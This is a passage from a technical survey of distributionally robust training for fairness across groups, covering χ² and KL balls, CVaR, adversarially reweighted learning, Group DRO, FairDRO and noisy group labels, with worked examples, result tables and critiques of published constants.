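$$R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_k R_k(\theta),\qquad R_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(\theta)].$$

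Each group's distribution $P_k$ is a reweighting of the population that keeps the group's members and drops everyone else. The worst-case loss is the maximum over all reweightings in the uncertainty set, so if the set contains $P_k$, the worst-case loss is at least the group's loss $R_k$. If the radius is large enough for the set to contain every group, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on every group's loss.

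The radius this takes follows from two facts about the weight $w=dP_k/dP$. It averages 1 under $P$, and it never exceeds $1/\alpha_k$, because $\alpha_kP_k$ is one part of $P$. Hence

$$D_{\chi^2}(P_k\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\,\mathbb{E}_P[w]-1=\frac1{\alpha_k}-1.$$

The two sides are equal when the groups do not overlap, because $w$ is then either 0 or $1/\alpha_k$. If every share is at least $\alpha$, a ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$ contains every group.

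Hashimoto and colleagues publish a larger radius, $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, because their proof replaces $(w-1)^2$ with its largest possible value at every point. For a group with a fifth of the population, their radius is 16, but 4 is enough. This step also fails for groups with more than half the population. For example, if a group with 80% of the population has loss 1 and everyone else has loss 0, the published radius is 0.0625, and the worst-case loss at that radius is 0.9, below the group's own loss. This does not matter in practice, because the smallest of two or more groups has at most half the population, and a radius that covers it covers the others.

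The excess matters more, because an adversary with χ² radius $r$ can put all the weight on a fraction of the data as small as $1/(1+r)$. The last column of the table gives that fraction for the published radius. The bottom row uses the smallest group in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Smallest group's share α | Sufficient radius, 1/α − 1 | Published radius, (1/α − 1)² | Smallest fraction that can take all the weight at the published radius |
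|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 4.78% | 19.9 | 397 | 0.25% |

The threshold formula used in training widens the set again. Its constant, $\sqrt{1+2(1/\alpha-1)^2}$, is correct for the version of χ² with a factor of ½, but the paper defines the divergence without that factor. Under the paper's definition, the constant corresponds to a radius of 32 at $\alpha=0.2$.

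### What the excess costs

Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, 20 from a minority group and 80 from the majority. Each minority example has a loss of 1.0. In the majority, 76 examples have a loss of 0.2 and four have a loss of 3.0, so the average is 0.34. The worst-group loss is therefore the minority's average, 1.0.

| Rule | Weight at loss 0.2 | Weight at 1.0 (minority) | Weight at 3.0 | Bound on the worst group's loss |
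|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 4 on average | 5 | 1.40 |
| χ², r = 4 | 0.10 | 2.74 | 9.34 | 1.68 |
| χ², r = 16 | 0 | 0.90 | 20.5 | 2.64 |
| χ², r = 32 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 3.00 |

Every bound is valid, but at the published radius the minority's examples get less weight than under ERM, and at a radius of 32 they get none. Training then concentrates on four people from the group that is already well served. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as the worst case for their approach, where a group has a low average loss but a high-loss tail about as large as the smallest group. They expect the bound to be tight when all members of a group have the same loss.

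The bound can be loose for classification error, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If at least a fraction $\alpha$ of all predictions are wrong, the adversary can put all its weight on mistakes. The bound is then 1, which no classifier's loss can exceed.

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples, is at least as high as the average loss of any group with a share of at least $\alpha$. It bounds that group's loss more tightly than the χ² ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$, which contains all the reweightings allowed under CVaR. Hashimoto and colleagues chose χ² because it was easy to optimise and did better than other f-divergences in their tests.

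### When badly served users leave

A high loss can also shrink a group. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains in rounds on its current users' data. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in one round, it has

$$\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

in the next, on average. Here $b_k$ is the number of newcomers and $\nu(R)$ is the fraction of users who stay when their group's loss is $R$, which falls as $R$ rises. At a constant loss the group settles at $b_k/(1-\nu(R_k))$ users. If people leave at the rate at which the classifier errs, and 1,000 join each round, a group with 5% errors levels off at 20,000 users and a group with 50% errors at 2,000. The smaller group then has less influence on the next model, which serves it worse. They call this disparity amplification.

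ERM can start this process even when both groups begin with equal numbers and equal losses. Return to the groups at −1 and +1 with squared loss. With equal numbers, ERM gives $\theta=0$, and both groups have a loss of 1. Let the fraction who stay be $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$. For $K$ groups of equal size and equal loss, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable whenever

$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\nabla L^{\top}\right)\;>\;\frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

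The left side measures how strongly a change in the groups' shares changes their losses. Here $\nabla L$ lists the gradient of each group's loss, $H$ is the second derivative of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The right side measures how much of a disturbance the flow of users can absorb. In the example, $\nabla L=(2,-2)$ and $H=2$, so the left side is 4. The right side is only $2(e-1)\approx3.4$, so the balance is unstable.

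If chance leaves the +1 group 1% above its steady size and the −1 group 1% below, ERM moves $\theta$ to 0.01. The losses become 0.98 and 1.02, so a slightly larger share of the +1 group stays. After the newcomers arrive, the imbalance is about 1.1%, and it keeps growing until $\theta$ reaches one group's mean. With absolute distance instead of squared distance, ERM jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups are unequal, and no retention function can make the balance stable.

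Worst-case training, by contrast, keeps $\theta$ at 0 in the same round, because the adversary can undo a 1% imbalance with a χ² radius of 0.0001. Both groups keep the same fraction of their users, and because newcomers arrive in equal numbers, the imbalance shrinks to about 0.37%.

For the general case, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if every group starts with more than a share $\alpha$ of users, makes up more than $\alpha$ of the newcomers and has a low enough loss, then every group is still above $\alpha$ in the next round and the same radius still covers it. How low the loss must be depends on how users respond to it. For example, if $\alpha=0.2$, a group supplies 30% of newcomers, and no group keeps more than 90% of its members, then that group must keep at least 85%. They admit that the condition is hard to verify in practice, since the operator would have to know the retention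 function.

### A simulation and an autocomplete study

The simulation has two groups of points in the plane and two classes. One straight line classifies both groups well, but the best line for either group alone is right only half the time on the other. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 per round. Under empirical risk minimization (ERM), chance differences between the groups grew, and in most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training with a threshold set for $\alpha=0.2$ kept accuracy near 0.8. In a separate test with unequal groups, it kept 75% accuracy on a minority that made up 1% of the data. The simulation favours worst-case training, because a classifier that suits both groups exists and the reweighting only has to keep the model near it.

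The second experiment measured how people responded to a real system. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard-American English. They set the share of African-American English at five levels from 10% to 90%, and at each level trained one model with ERM and one with worst-case reweighting. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with one model's suggestions. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system again. The experiment collected 50 responses for each pairing of model and dialect, or 1,000 in total.

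Hashimoto and colleagues interpolated these answers over all possible shares and ran the feedback model on them. Worst-case training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off. The minority ended up more satisfied than the majority. The researchers attribute this to users valuing completed slang more than completed common words.

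The satisfaction scores are real, but the departures are simulated, with retention measured by a yes-or-no question. Hashimoto and colleagues assigned each worker a dialect and had them copy tweets written in it, so the study tests the suggestions on a dialect and gives less evidence about the people who speak it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that the method is "unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications such as classifiers for loans, criminality ...". The examples that the adversary emphasises may not match the demographic groups that have suffered historical discrimination, and the objective does not require them to. High-loss outliers can also be indistinguishable from a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can be both fair to hidden groups and robust to outliers.

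### A second network that sets the weights

Lahoti and colleagues narrow the adversary's choice by making it describe the people it favours. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second network $f_\phi$ reads an example's features and label and returns a number between 0 and 1. The weight is

$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The two networks train in turn, the classifier to lower the weighted loss and the second network to raise it. The second network is not given group membership, but it can raise the weight of a region of the data where the classifier does badly, such as low-income postcodes with positive labels. Lahoti and colleagues call such regions "computationally identifiable". Errors scattered at random over the data form no region, so a simple network cannot single them out.

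These weights average 2, and every example keeps at least 1, so half of the total weight is always spread evenly, as in ERM. If $f_\phi$ were 1 for a group with a fifth of the data and 0 for everyone else, the group's examples would have weight 6 and the rest would have weight 1. Rescaled to average 1, these weights are 3 and 0.5, the same as the χ² adversary's at radius 1 in the earlier ten-example data. How finely the second network can distinguish people depends on its form, and a linear one worked best on the small datasets in the reported tests.

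They trained small networks on Adult, law-school records (LSAC) and COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. They removed race and sex from the data, chose settings without group information, and gave the comparison models extra hidden units to offset ARL's second network. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the AUC for everyone, then for the worst group.

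| Data | ERM | χ² worst case (better-tuned version) | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.899 / 0.869 | 0.907 / 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.709 / 0.683 | 0.823 / 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 / 0.674 | 0.699 / 0.616 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

ARL improved on ERM by about a point on Adult and LSAC, both for the worst group and overall. On COMPAS the worst group lost 1.6 points, although the smallest group gained 1.1. The χ² method did far worse than ERM on two of the three datasets. On Adult and LSAC, ARL also did better than weighting groups in inverse proportion to their known sizes, which suggests that group size is a poor guide to who needs extra weight.

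Lahoti and colleagues explain the COMPAS result by showing that a linear model has trouble inferring race from the other columns there. Its accuracy was 0.61 on COMPAS, against 0.90 on Adult and 0.94 on LSAC. The order differs for sex, which the model inferred with an accuracy of 0.78 on COMPAS and 0.58 on LSAC, where ARL did help. Accuracy is also a weak measure, since a model that always guesses the largest group scores 0.90 when that group is 90% of the data. Lahoti and colleagues also suspect that COMPAS has noisy labels. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) called a clear explanation of the failure "of critical importance" because researchers use the dataset so widely.

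ARL's gains may also come partly from correcting the imbalance between classes. Only 23% of the people in Adult have the positive label, and ARL gave all of them high weights, including those the classifier already got right.

Lahoti and colleagues also tested the methods after flipping a random fraction of the Adult labels. ARL and the χ² method, set for $\alpha=0.2$, did about equally well for women until a fifth of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, the χ² method's performance dropped sharply. ARL also got worse as noise rose. Lahoti and colleagues make no claim for groups that the features and labels carry no information about.

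### Weights from gradients

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, return to the setting where the trainer knows only the smallest group's share $\alpha$, and first explain how to estimate it without collecting group labels. Each person flips a coin and, on tails, truthfully answers "female" or "male". On heads they flip again and say "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If a fraction $\beta$ of all answers is "female", the estimated share of women is $2\beta-\tfrac12$, so if 35% of answers are "female", the estimate is 20%. No single answer is conclusive, because a woman says "female" with probability ¾ and a man with probability ¼.

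Their method, intrinsic reweighting, weights an example by what training on it would do for the worst-off. Let $F$ be the loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples, as in CVaR. The weight is

$$w_i\;\propto\;\big(\nabla F(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\big)_+ ,$$

which is positive when a gradient step on example $i$ would also lower $F$, and zero otherwise. In the toy problem at $\theta=-0.8$ with $\alpha=0.1$, the gradient of $F$ is the minority's, −3.6. Majority examples have a gradient of +0.4, which points the other way, so they get no weight. Now add a few people whose value is 0. Their loss is only 0.64, but their gradient is −1.6, and each gets 44% of a minority member's weight. CVaR would give them none.

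Li and colleagues argue that the gradient drives training, so a high loss alone does not make an example useful. They give two examples for a one-feature classifier, with losses of 0.13 and 0.39 but the same gradient of about −0.24 (if the first label is 1, not 0 as printed). They are right, but this does not show that weights based on the loss are wrong, since those weights give the exact gradient of the worst-case loss. A likelier advantage of their method is that more examples contribute to each step, since the worst 4.78% of a batch of 128 is only six examples.

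The tests cover Adult, law-school records, COMPAS and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used here for recognising hair colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with overall accuracy in brackets. Blind Pareto fairness is an adversarial method that guarantees every example a minimum weight. The method in the last row uses the group labels in training.

| Method | Adult (α = 4.78%) | Law school (2.74%) | COMPAS (9.46%) | CelebA (7.23%) |
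|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² worst case | 69.7 (76.3) | 56.1 (79.9) | 47.7 (54.9) | 45.9 (52.2) |
| CVaR | 69.9 (75.1) | 57.1 (75.0) | 48.8 (53.4) | 64.8 (69.0) |
| Blind Pareto fairness | 76.9 (82.1) | 75.9 (87.0) | 56.4 (59.9) | 90.3 (92.9) |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 79.8 (84.4) | 77.4 (87.2) | 64.6 (66.3) | 91.1 (92.4) |
| Minimax Pareto fairness, with group labels | 81.2 (85.3) | 78.7 (88.3) | 63.9 (66.4) | 91.6 (92.9) |

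Intrinsic reweighting comes within about 1.5 points of the method that uses group labels. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training (ERM), so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improves on it. Adult has about four negative cases for each positive one, so always predicting the negative class is right about 80% of the time, which is higher than the overall accuracy of either the χ² method or CVaR.

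Li and colleagues attribute the χ² method's poor results to its radius, which grows quickly as $\alpha$ falls. The published formula gives a radius of 397 for Adult, twenty times what the bound requires. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CVaR has no excess radius and did hardly better on the three tabular datasets. Both methods were also sensitive to the value of $\alpha$, while the results of intrinsic reweighting changed little when Li and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from a third to five times the true share.

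In a side result on Adult, the group with the lowest accuracy made up about 63% of the training data, which weakens the premise that the smallest group fares worst. A radius of 0.59 covers a group that large, but a trainer who knows only $\alpha$ must use a radius of at least 19.9.

When Li and colleagues added a step that removes outliers, intrinsic reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.9% on COMPAS, against 62.6% for ARL. The gap is smaller than the spread between runs. On CelebA the figures were 92.1% and 86.9%, but ARL's results there varied by ten points from run to run. Intrinsic reweighting needs a separate gradient for every example and takes about twice as long as CVaR. For CelebA, Li and colleagues used only the last few layers of the network. These experiments used modest models and don't settle whether any weighting changes what a very large network learns.

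### Does the ball contain too much?

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, object to the uncertainty set itself. They calculate how large a KL ball must be to contain every population in which one group's share lies between 10% and 90%. The radius must be at least 1.15 if the group is 20% of the training data, and 0.37 if it is half. A ball that large also contains populations in which the groups keep their shares but the features or labels within them are distributed differently. Taturyan and colleagues argue that these within-group changes determine the worst-case loss, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would do if only the demographic mix changed.

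The guarantee holds despite this objection. The KL divergence of a group from the whole population is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, because the weight never exceeds $1/\alpha$. A KL ball of that radius therefore contains every group, and the worst-case loss over the ball bounds each group's loss, whatever else the ball contains. The paper's phrase "arbitrarily corrupt" is also too strong. The KL adversary can only reweight existing examples, and putting all its weight on a fraction $s$ of them requires a radius of at least $\log(1/s)$. With a radius of 1.15, it cannot put all its weight on less than about 32% of the data.

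The objection is correct about the bound's tightness. In the hundred examples above, the minority's loss is 1.0 and the χ² bound at radius 4 is 1.68. The whole difference comes from reweighting within the groups, because an adversary that could only shift weight between them could not raise the weighted loss above 1.0.

Part of that difference comes from having no labels. If the trainer knows only that every group has at least 20 of the 100 members, then any 20 people might be a group, including the four with a loss of 3.0 together with 16 of those with a loss of 1.0. Their average loss is 1.4, which is the CVaR value, and no smaller value would be an upper bound on the loss of every possible group. The remaining 0.28 comes from the shape of the χ² ball.

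Taturyan and colleagues propose an alternative that considers only changes in the groups' shares. It weights each person by the ratio of their group's new share to its old one, so it needs group labels during training. It keeps the rate of positive predictions steady as the shares change, but does not bound the worst-off group's loss. A trainer without group labels cannot distinguish the corruptions in the ball from the groups that the minimax method is meant to protect.

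## Protecting groups that are labelled

When every training example carries a group label, the trainer can forbid the adversary to reweight within groups. In Group DRO the adversary chooses one weight per group, and all members of a group share it equally. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted this idea to large neural networks. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ of the $m$ groups, and the training problem is

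$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_g R_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, and the adversary reaches the largest by putting all its weight on that group.

In the hundred examples above, this lowers the worst-case loss from 1.68 under the χ² ball to 1.0, the minority's loss. The four majority members with a loss of 3.0 get no extra weight, because they cannot gain any unless their whole group does. The same rule limits the effect of a single wrong label. But many wrong labels in one group raise its average loss, and the whole group then gains weight, including the mislabelled examples.

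Sagawa and colleagues form groups from combinations of the label and an attribute that misleads the classifier. The Waterbirds dataset has four such groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. The classifier does not use group labels after training. In their experiments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points, but only with enough regularisation to stop the network fitting every training example.

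Taturyan and colleagues object that Group DRO cannot change the mix of groups among positive examples independently of the mix among negative ones, as comparing true positive rates requires. That is true if the groups are purely demographic. If each group combines a label and an attribute, the adversary has a separate weight for each combination and can change the two mixes independently.

### The online algorithm

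Finding the worst group exactly would take a pass over all the data before every gradient step. The threshold method for CVaR does not help, because here the threshold would apply to a group's average loss, and one sampled example gives a biased estimate of how far that average exceeds it. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight for each group and update it along with the model. Each round has four steps:

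1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move $\theta$ by a gradient step on the example, scaled by $q_g$.

In the toy problem with groups at −1 and +1, suppose training starts from the ERM solution $\theta=-0.8$ with equal weights and both step sizes at 0.1, and the first round draws the +1 group. Its loss is 3.24, so its weight rises from 0.5 to $0.5\times e^{0.324}=0.691$. Renormalising gives 0.58 for this group and 0.42 for the other. The gradient is −3.6, so $\theta$ moves to $-0.8+0.1\times0.58\times3.6=-0.59$.

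Suppose the second round draws the −1 group. Its loss is now 0.17, so its weight barely grows, from 0.420 to 0.424 after renormalising. The gradient is 0.82, and $\theta$ falls back to −0.63. Together, the two rounds moved the model towards the badly served group. For convex losses, the average of $\theta$ over the rounds converges to the minimax solution, which is 0 here. A training run takes less than 5% longer than with ERM, because computing losses and gradients takes most of the time.

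Uniform sampling is inefficient when there are many groups. Each update needs an estimate of all $m$ group losses, and an unbiased estimate from one uniformly chosen group has to multiply that group's loss by $m$, which makes it noisy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calculate that the algorithm needs on the order of $m^2\log m/\epsilon^2$ examples to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Drawing one example from every group in each round reduces this to $m\log m/\epsilon^2$, close to the proven minimum of $m/\epsilon^2$. With 64 groups, these bounds imply that this method needs about 64 times fewer examples.

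They reach the same total with a single example per round. The algorithm draws group $g$ with probability $q_g$ and takes an ordinary gradient step, as Namkoong and Duchi's method does with single examples. It then updates the weights using a term based on the sampled loss, divided by $q_g$ plus a small constant. The constant biases the estimate slightly but keeps it from becoming huge when the algorithm draws a group with a tiny weight.

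Fixing group weights in advance cannot generally replace minimax training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting has the minimax solution among its minimisers, but finding that weighting requires solving the minimax problem first. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weighting. In their counterexample with two data points, a compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on its worse point, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a loss of 1.0 on its worse point. This can happen when each extreme model has loss 0 on one point and 1 on the other. For any weighting, the better extreme then has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, which is lower than the compromise model's.

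### Between the worst group and the average

Group DRO as described ignores every group but the worst. If one group's loss is high for reasons no model can fix, such as many wrong labels, the others get no weight until their losses rise to the same level. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, soften this with an f-divergence penalty on the group weights:

$$\max_q\;\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)-\nu\,D_f(q\,\|\,u),$$

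where $u$ is a reference weighting and $\nu\ge0$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the KL divergence the best weights are

$$q_g=\frac{u_g\exp(R_g/\nu)}{\sum_h u_h\exp(R_h/\nu)}.$$

The online algorithm's exponential update has the same form, with the previous round's weights as the reference and $1/\eta_q$ in place of $\nu$.

At $\nu=0$ the adversary puts all the weight on the worst group. As $\nu$ grows, the weights approach $u$. Cao and colleagues set $u$ to equal weights, so their limit is the group-balanced average. The limit is ERM only if $u$ equals the groups' shares of the data. The table gives the minority's share of the total weight for the hundred examples, where the group losses are 1.0 and 0.34, with the weighted loss in brackets.

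| Penalty ν | Equal weights as reference | Shares of the data as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| 0.2 | 96% (0.98) | 87% (0.92) |
| 0.5 | 79% (0.86) | 48% (0.66) |
| 2 | 58% (0.72) | 26% (0.51) |
| very large | 50% (0.67) | 20% (0.47) |

Cao and colleagues' theory covers learning a single artificial neuron, which is a non-convex problem, with arbitrary label noise inside the groups. Under conditions on the inputs, their algorithm finds parameters whose squared distance from the best neuron's is at most a constant times that neuron's loss on its worst group, plus a small error. The algorithm does not detect wrong labels, and if noise raises the best neuron's loss, the bound loosens in proportion. The paper also reports promising results from using the algorithm's update in language-model pretraining, where the groups are sources of text.

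### FairDRO: a penalty on the gap

*Re-weighting based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduces FairDRO, which targets the accuracy gap between groups directly. Lowering the worst group's loss does not make groups equal. For each class $y$, $\Delta_y$ is the largest difference between any two groups in the classifier's accuracy on true members of that class. The average of $\Delta_y$ over the classes is the difference of conditional accuracy. With two classes, it is zero when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates.

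Let $R_a$ be group $a$'s error rate within the class, and let $\bar R$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of these rates over the $|A|$ groups. Jung and colleagues prove that

$$\sqrt2\,s\;\le\;\Delta_y\;\le\;\sqrt2\,|A|\,s,$$

so the gap vanishes exactly when the spread does. For two groups $\Delta_y=2s$. With more groups the ratio depends on the pattern of errors. Error rates of 10, 10, 10 and 30% have the same gap as 10, 10, 30 and 30%, but a spread of 8.7 points instead of 10. A penalty on the spread is then only a stand-in for a penalty on the gap.

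A χ² ball turns the spread into a minimax problem. Within one class, give group $a$ the weight $w_a=|A|\,q_a$, and let the average of $(w_a-1)^2$ over the groups be at most $\rho$. The adversary's best choice and the resulting worst-case loss are

$$w_a=1+\sqrt\rho\,\frac{R_a-\bar R}{s},\qquad \max_q\sum_a q_aR_a=\bar R+\sqrt\rho\,s .$$

This is the small-radius formula for single examples, applied to groups. For single examples, it failed once the radius was large enough to make a weight negative. Jung and colleagues allow negative weights, so the formula and its link to the gap hold at every radius. A weight can become negative once $\rho(|A|-1)>1$.

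Suppose a classifier misses 30% of the true cases in group A and 20% in group B. The mean is 25%, and each group is 5 points from it. At $\rho=0.25$ the adversary gives A three quarters of the weight, and the worst-case loss is 0.275. At $\rho=1$ it gives A all the weight, which is Group DRO within the class. At $\rho=4$ the weights are 1.5 on A and −0.5 on B, and the worst-case loss is 0.35.

A negative share means that each gradient step raises group B's loss. At $\rho=4$, letting B's misses rise from 20% to 28% while A stays at 30% lowers the objective from 0.35 to 0.31, so FairDRO can reward an error shift. (For two groups, the coefficient on the gap is $\sqrt\rho/2$. The published corollary puts it at $\sqrt{2\rho}$ or more, which appears to invert the constant.)

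With two groups, the optimal weights depend only on which group has the higher error rate, not on the size of the gap. They would flip whenever the order changed, so after each pass over the data FairDRO moves its weights only part of the way towards the new optimum, in steps that shrink to zero by the end of training. It computes the weights from error rates but trains the classifier on the usual log loss, because error rates have no useful gradient.

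In 2023 Jung and colleagues compared FairDRO with nine other fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS, UTKFace (faces sorted into three age classes, with four ethnic groups) and CivilComments (online comments to classify as toxic or not). They trained every method with a loss balanced over groups and classes, and plotted balanced accuracy against the gap between groups for many settings. FairDRO had the best trade-off on Adult, COMPAS and CivilComments. On UTKFace a method that learns from a second, already trained network reached higher accuracy. On COMPAS the weight on the better-served group went negative early in training and then settled, and the gap between the groups nearly closed. Replacing the minimax step with a direct penalty on the gap in log loss gave worse trade-offs, as did using a single adversary for all classes, except on Adult.

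### Fixed totals between groups, adaptive weights within them

Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, reverse the division of labour. They give every group the same total weight $c$, equal to the size of the largest group, and let the adversary distribute it within the group. For a group with $n$ examples it solves

$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i-\alpha\sum_i w_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i=c,$$

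and the closed-form answer is

$$w_i=\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\lambda}{2\alpha}\Big)_+,$$

with the threshold $\lambda$ set so that the weights add up to $c$. This is the χ² adversary again, with a fixed penalty and confined to one group. Take four examples with losses 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0, and $c=4$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the weights are 0.3, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.1. At $\alpha=0.2$ they are 0, 0, 0.75 and 3.25.

The weighted loss provably bounds the gaps between groups in true positive and true negative rates, up to a constant. The bound is weak evidence of fairness, because any method that keeps the loss low in every combination of group and label also keeps these gaps small. With two classes, a wrong prediction has a log loss of at least 0.69, so a low loss means a low error rate, and the gap between two error rates never exceeds the larger one.

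Their 2022 experiments used logistic regression. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the gaps between groups in true positive and true negative rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Adult | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1 / 14.6 / 7.9 | 71.6 / 8.3 / 6.4 | 65.2 / 21.1 / 17.4 |
| Fixed weights that balance the groups | 78.4 / 1.6 / 13.8 | 68.2 / 21.0 / 10.0 | 62.2 / 6.5 / 19.1 |
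| Chai and Wang | 82.4 / 1.7 / 7.2 | 70.6 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 63.4 / 1.0 / 0.2 |

The method closed most gaps but lowered accuracy by one to two points. Fixed weights often closed one gap and widened the other. The German credit figures are hard to believe. Each test set has 200 people, so one extra error in the smaller group changes a rate by at least a point, yet the reported gap in true negative rates is 0.14 points, with a spread of 0.12 over five splits.

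Chai and Wang also claim robustness to label noise. They corrupted labels in the same three datasets, splitting the errors equally between the larger and smaller groups, so the smaller group had the higher noise rate. As noise rose, their method's accuracy and gaps changed less than those of the other methods. They credit the loss-based weights within each group and the absence of an explicit fairness constraint, which noisy labels can distort.

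The weighting is unlikely to explain any robustness to label noise, because it favours high-loss examples, which often include wrong labels. The value of $\alpha$ is a likelier explanation. When no weight reaches zero, $w_i=c/n+(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/(2\alpha)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average loss. The search covered values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 20. At 20, an example whose loss is 2 above the average gains only 0.05 in weight, so training is close to plain group balancing. Each group's total weight is also fixed, so a noisy group cannot take weight from the others.

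*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines both kinds of adversary, with one set of weights over the groups and an uncertainty set inside each group. It reports higher worst-group accuracy and smaller disparities than methods that handle only one level. To handle outliers, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restricts Group DRO to the bulk of the data, which it identifies without labels, and adds a small allowance for contamination. In its test, worst-group accuracy was 49 points above ERM's and average accuracy was 6 points below, and both were better than Group DRO's.

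### When the group labels are wrong

Group labels can be wrong too. Survey respondents may hide their religion or sexual orientation, and image collections often use labels predicted by another classifier. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) study what a fairness constraint on the recorded groups guarantees for the true groups. A typical constraint is that no group's true positive rate may fall more than a set amount below the overall rate.

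Total variation distance measures the difference between a recorded group and the true one. It equals the share of weight that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 1,000 people truly belong to a group, the records also list 1,000, and 900 people are on both lists. Replacing 100 people turns one list into the other, so the total variation distance is at most 0.1. This bound is the rate of wrong group labels among the true members, and it serves as the radius. If the constraint holds on the recorded group, the true group can violate it by at most that amount.

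The argument requires the recorded group to be the same size as the true one. Suppose the records list all 1,000 true members and 1,000 outsiders. Every true member is labelled correctly, but half the recorded members are outsiders, so the distance can be 0.5. The noise in the paper's experiments also changes group sizes, because it moves a random fraction of people to another group picked at random. With groups of 80%, 10% and 10% and a 10% noise rate, each small group grows to 13.5% of the records, and a third of its recorded members are outsiders. A radius of 0.1 is then too small to guarantee anything.

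Wang and colleagues satisfy the constraint on the true groups by requiring it to hold for every distribution within the radius of the recorded group. If the recorded group has 100 true cases and the classifier finds 80, an adversary with radius 0.1 may swap ten of the found cases for ten missed ones from anywhere in the data, which lowers the rate to 70% in the worst case. To guarantee a rate of 80%, the classifier must therefore find 90% of the true cases in the recorded group, and much of that 10-point margin may be unnecessary.

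Their alternative needs a small extra dataset with both true and recorded groups. They use it to estimate how often a person recorded in group $k$ belongs to group $j$. Each example then gets a probability of belonging to each true group, and the adversary may vary these probabilities only in ways that match the estimates. Practitioners can include known biases this way, such as respondents favouring one socially acceptable answer. The practical version of the algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and the version that has one requires too much computation to run.

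Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on the Adult dataset, with three race groups, and on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, grouped by education. As the noise rate rose from 10% to 50%, training on the recorded groups violated the constraints on the true groups by larger amounts. Both robust approaches met the constraints on average at every noise level but made more errors, and the total variation approach made the most. With correct group labels, the constraints raised the error rate on Adult only slightly, from 14.5% to 14.6%. The extra errors came from not knowing who was in which group, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their radius is often too cautious.

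*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to AUC, computed for every pairing of groups with positives from one and negatives from the other. A pair of examples is misassigned if either group label is wrong, so the radius is larger. If 10% of group labels are wrong independently, the radius is $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

For photographs, they estimate the noise rate with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They count a label as wrong if the image matches "a photo without a {group}" at least as well as "a photo of a {group}". On a deepfake dataset, this gave an estimate of 2%. Of the five radii they tried on that dataset, 0.02 worked best. They take this as confirmation, although the best radius need not equal the noise rate.

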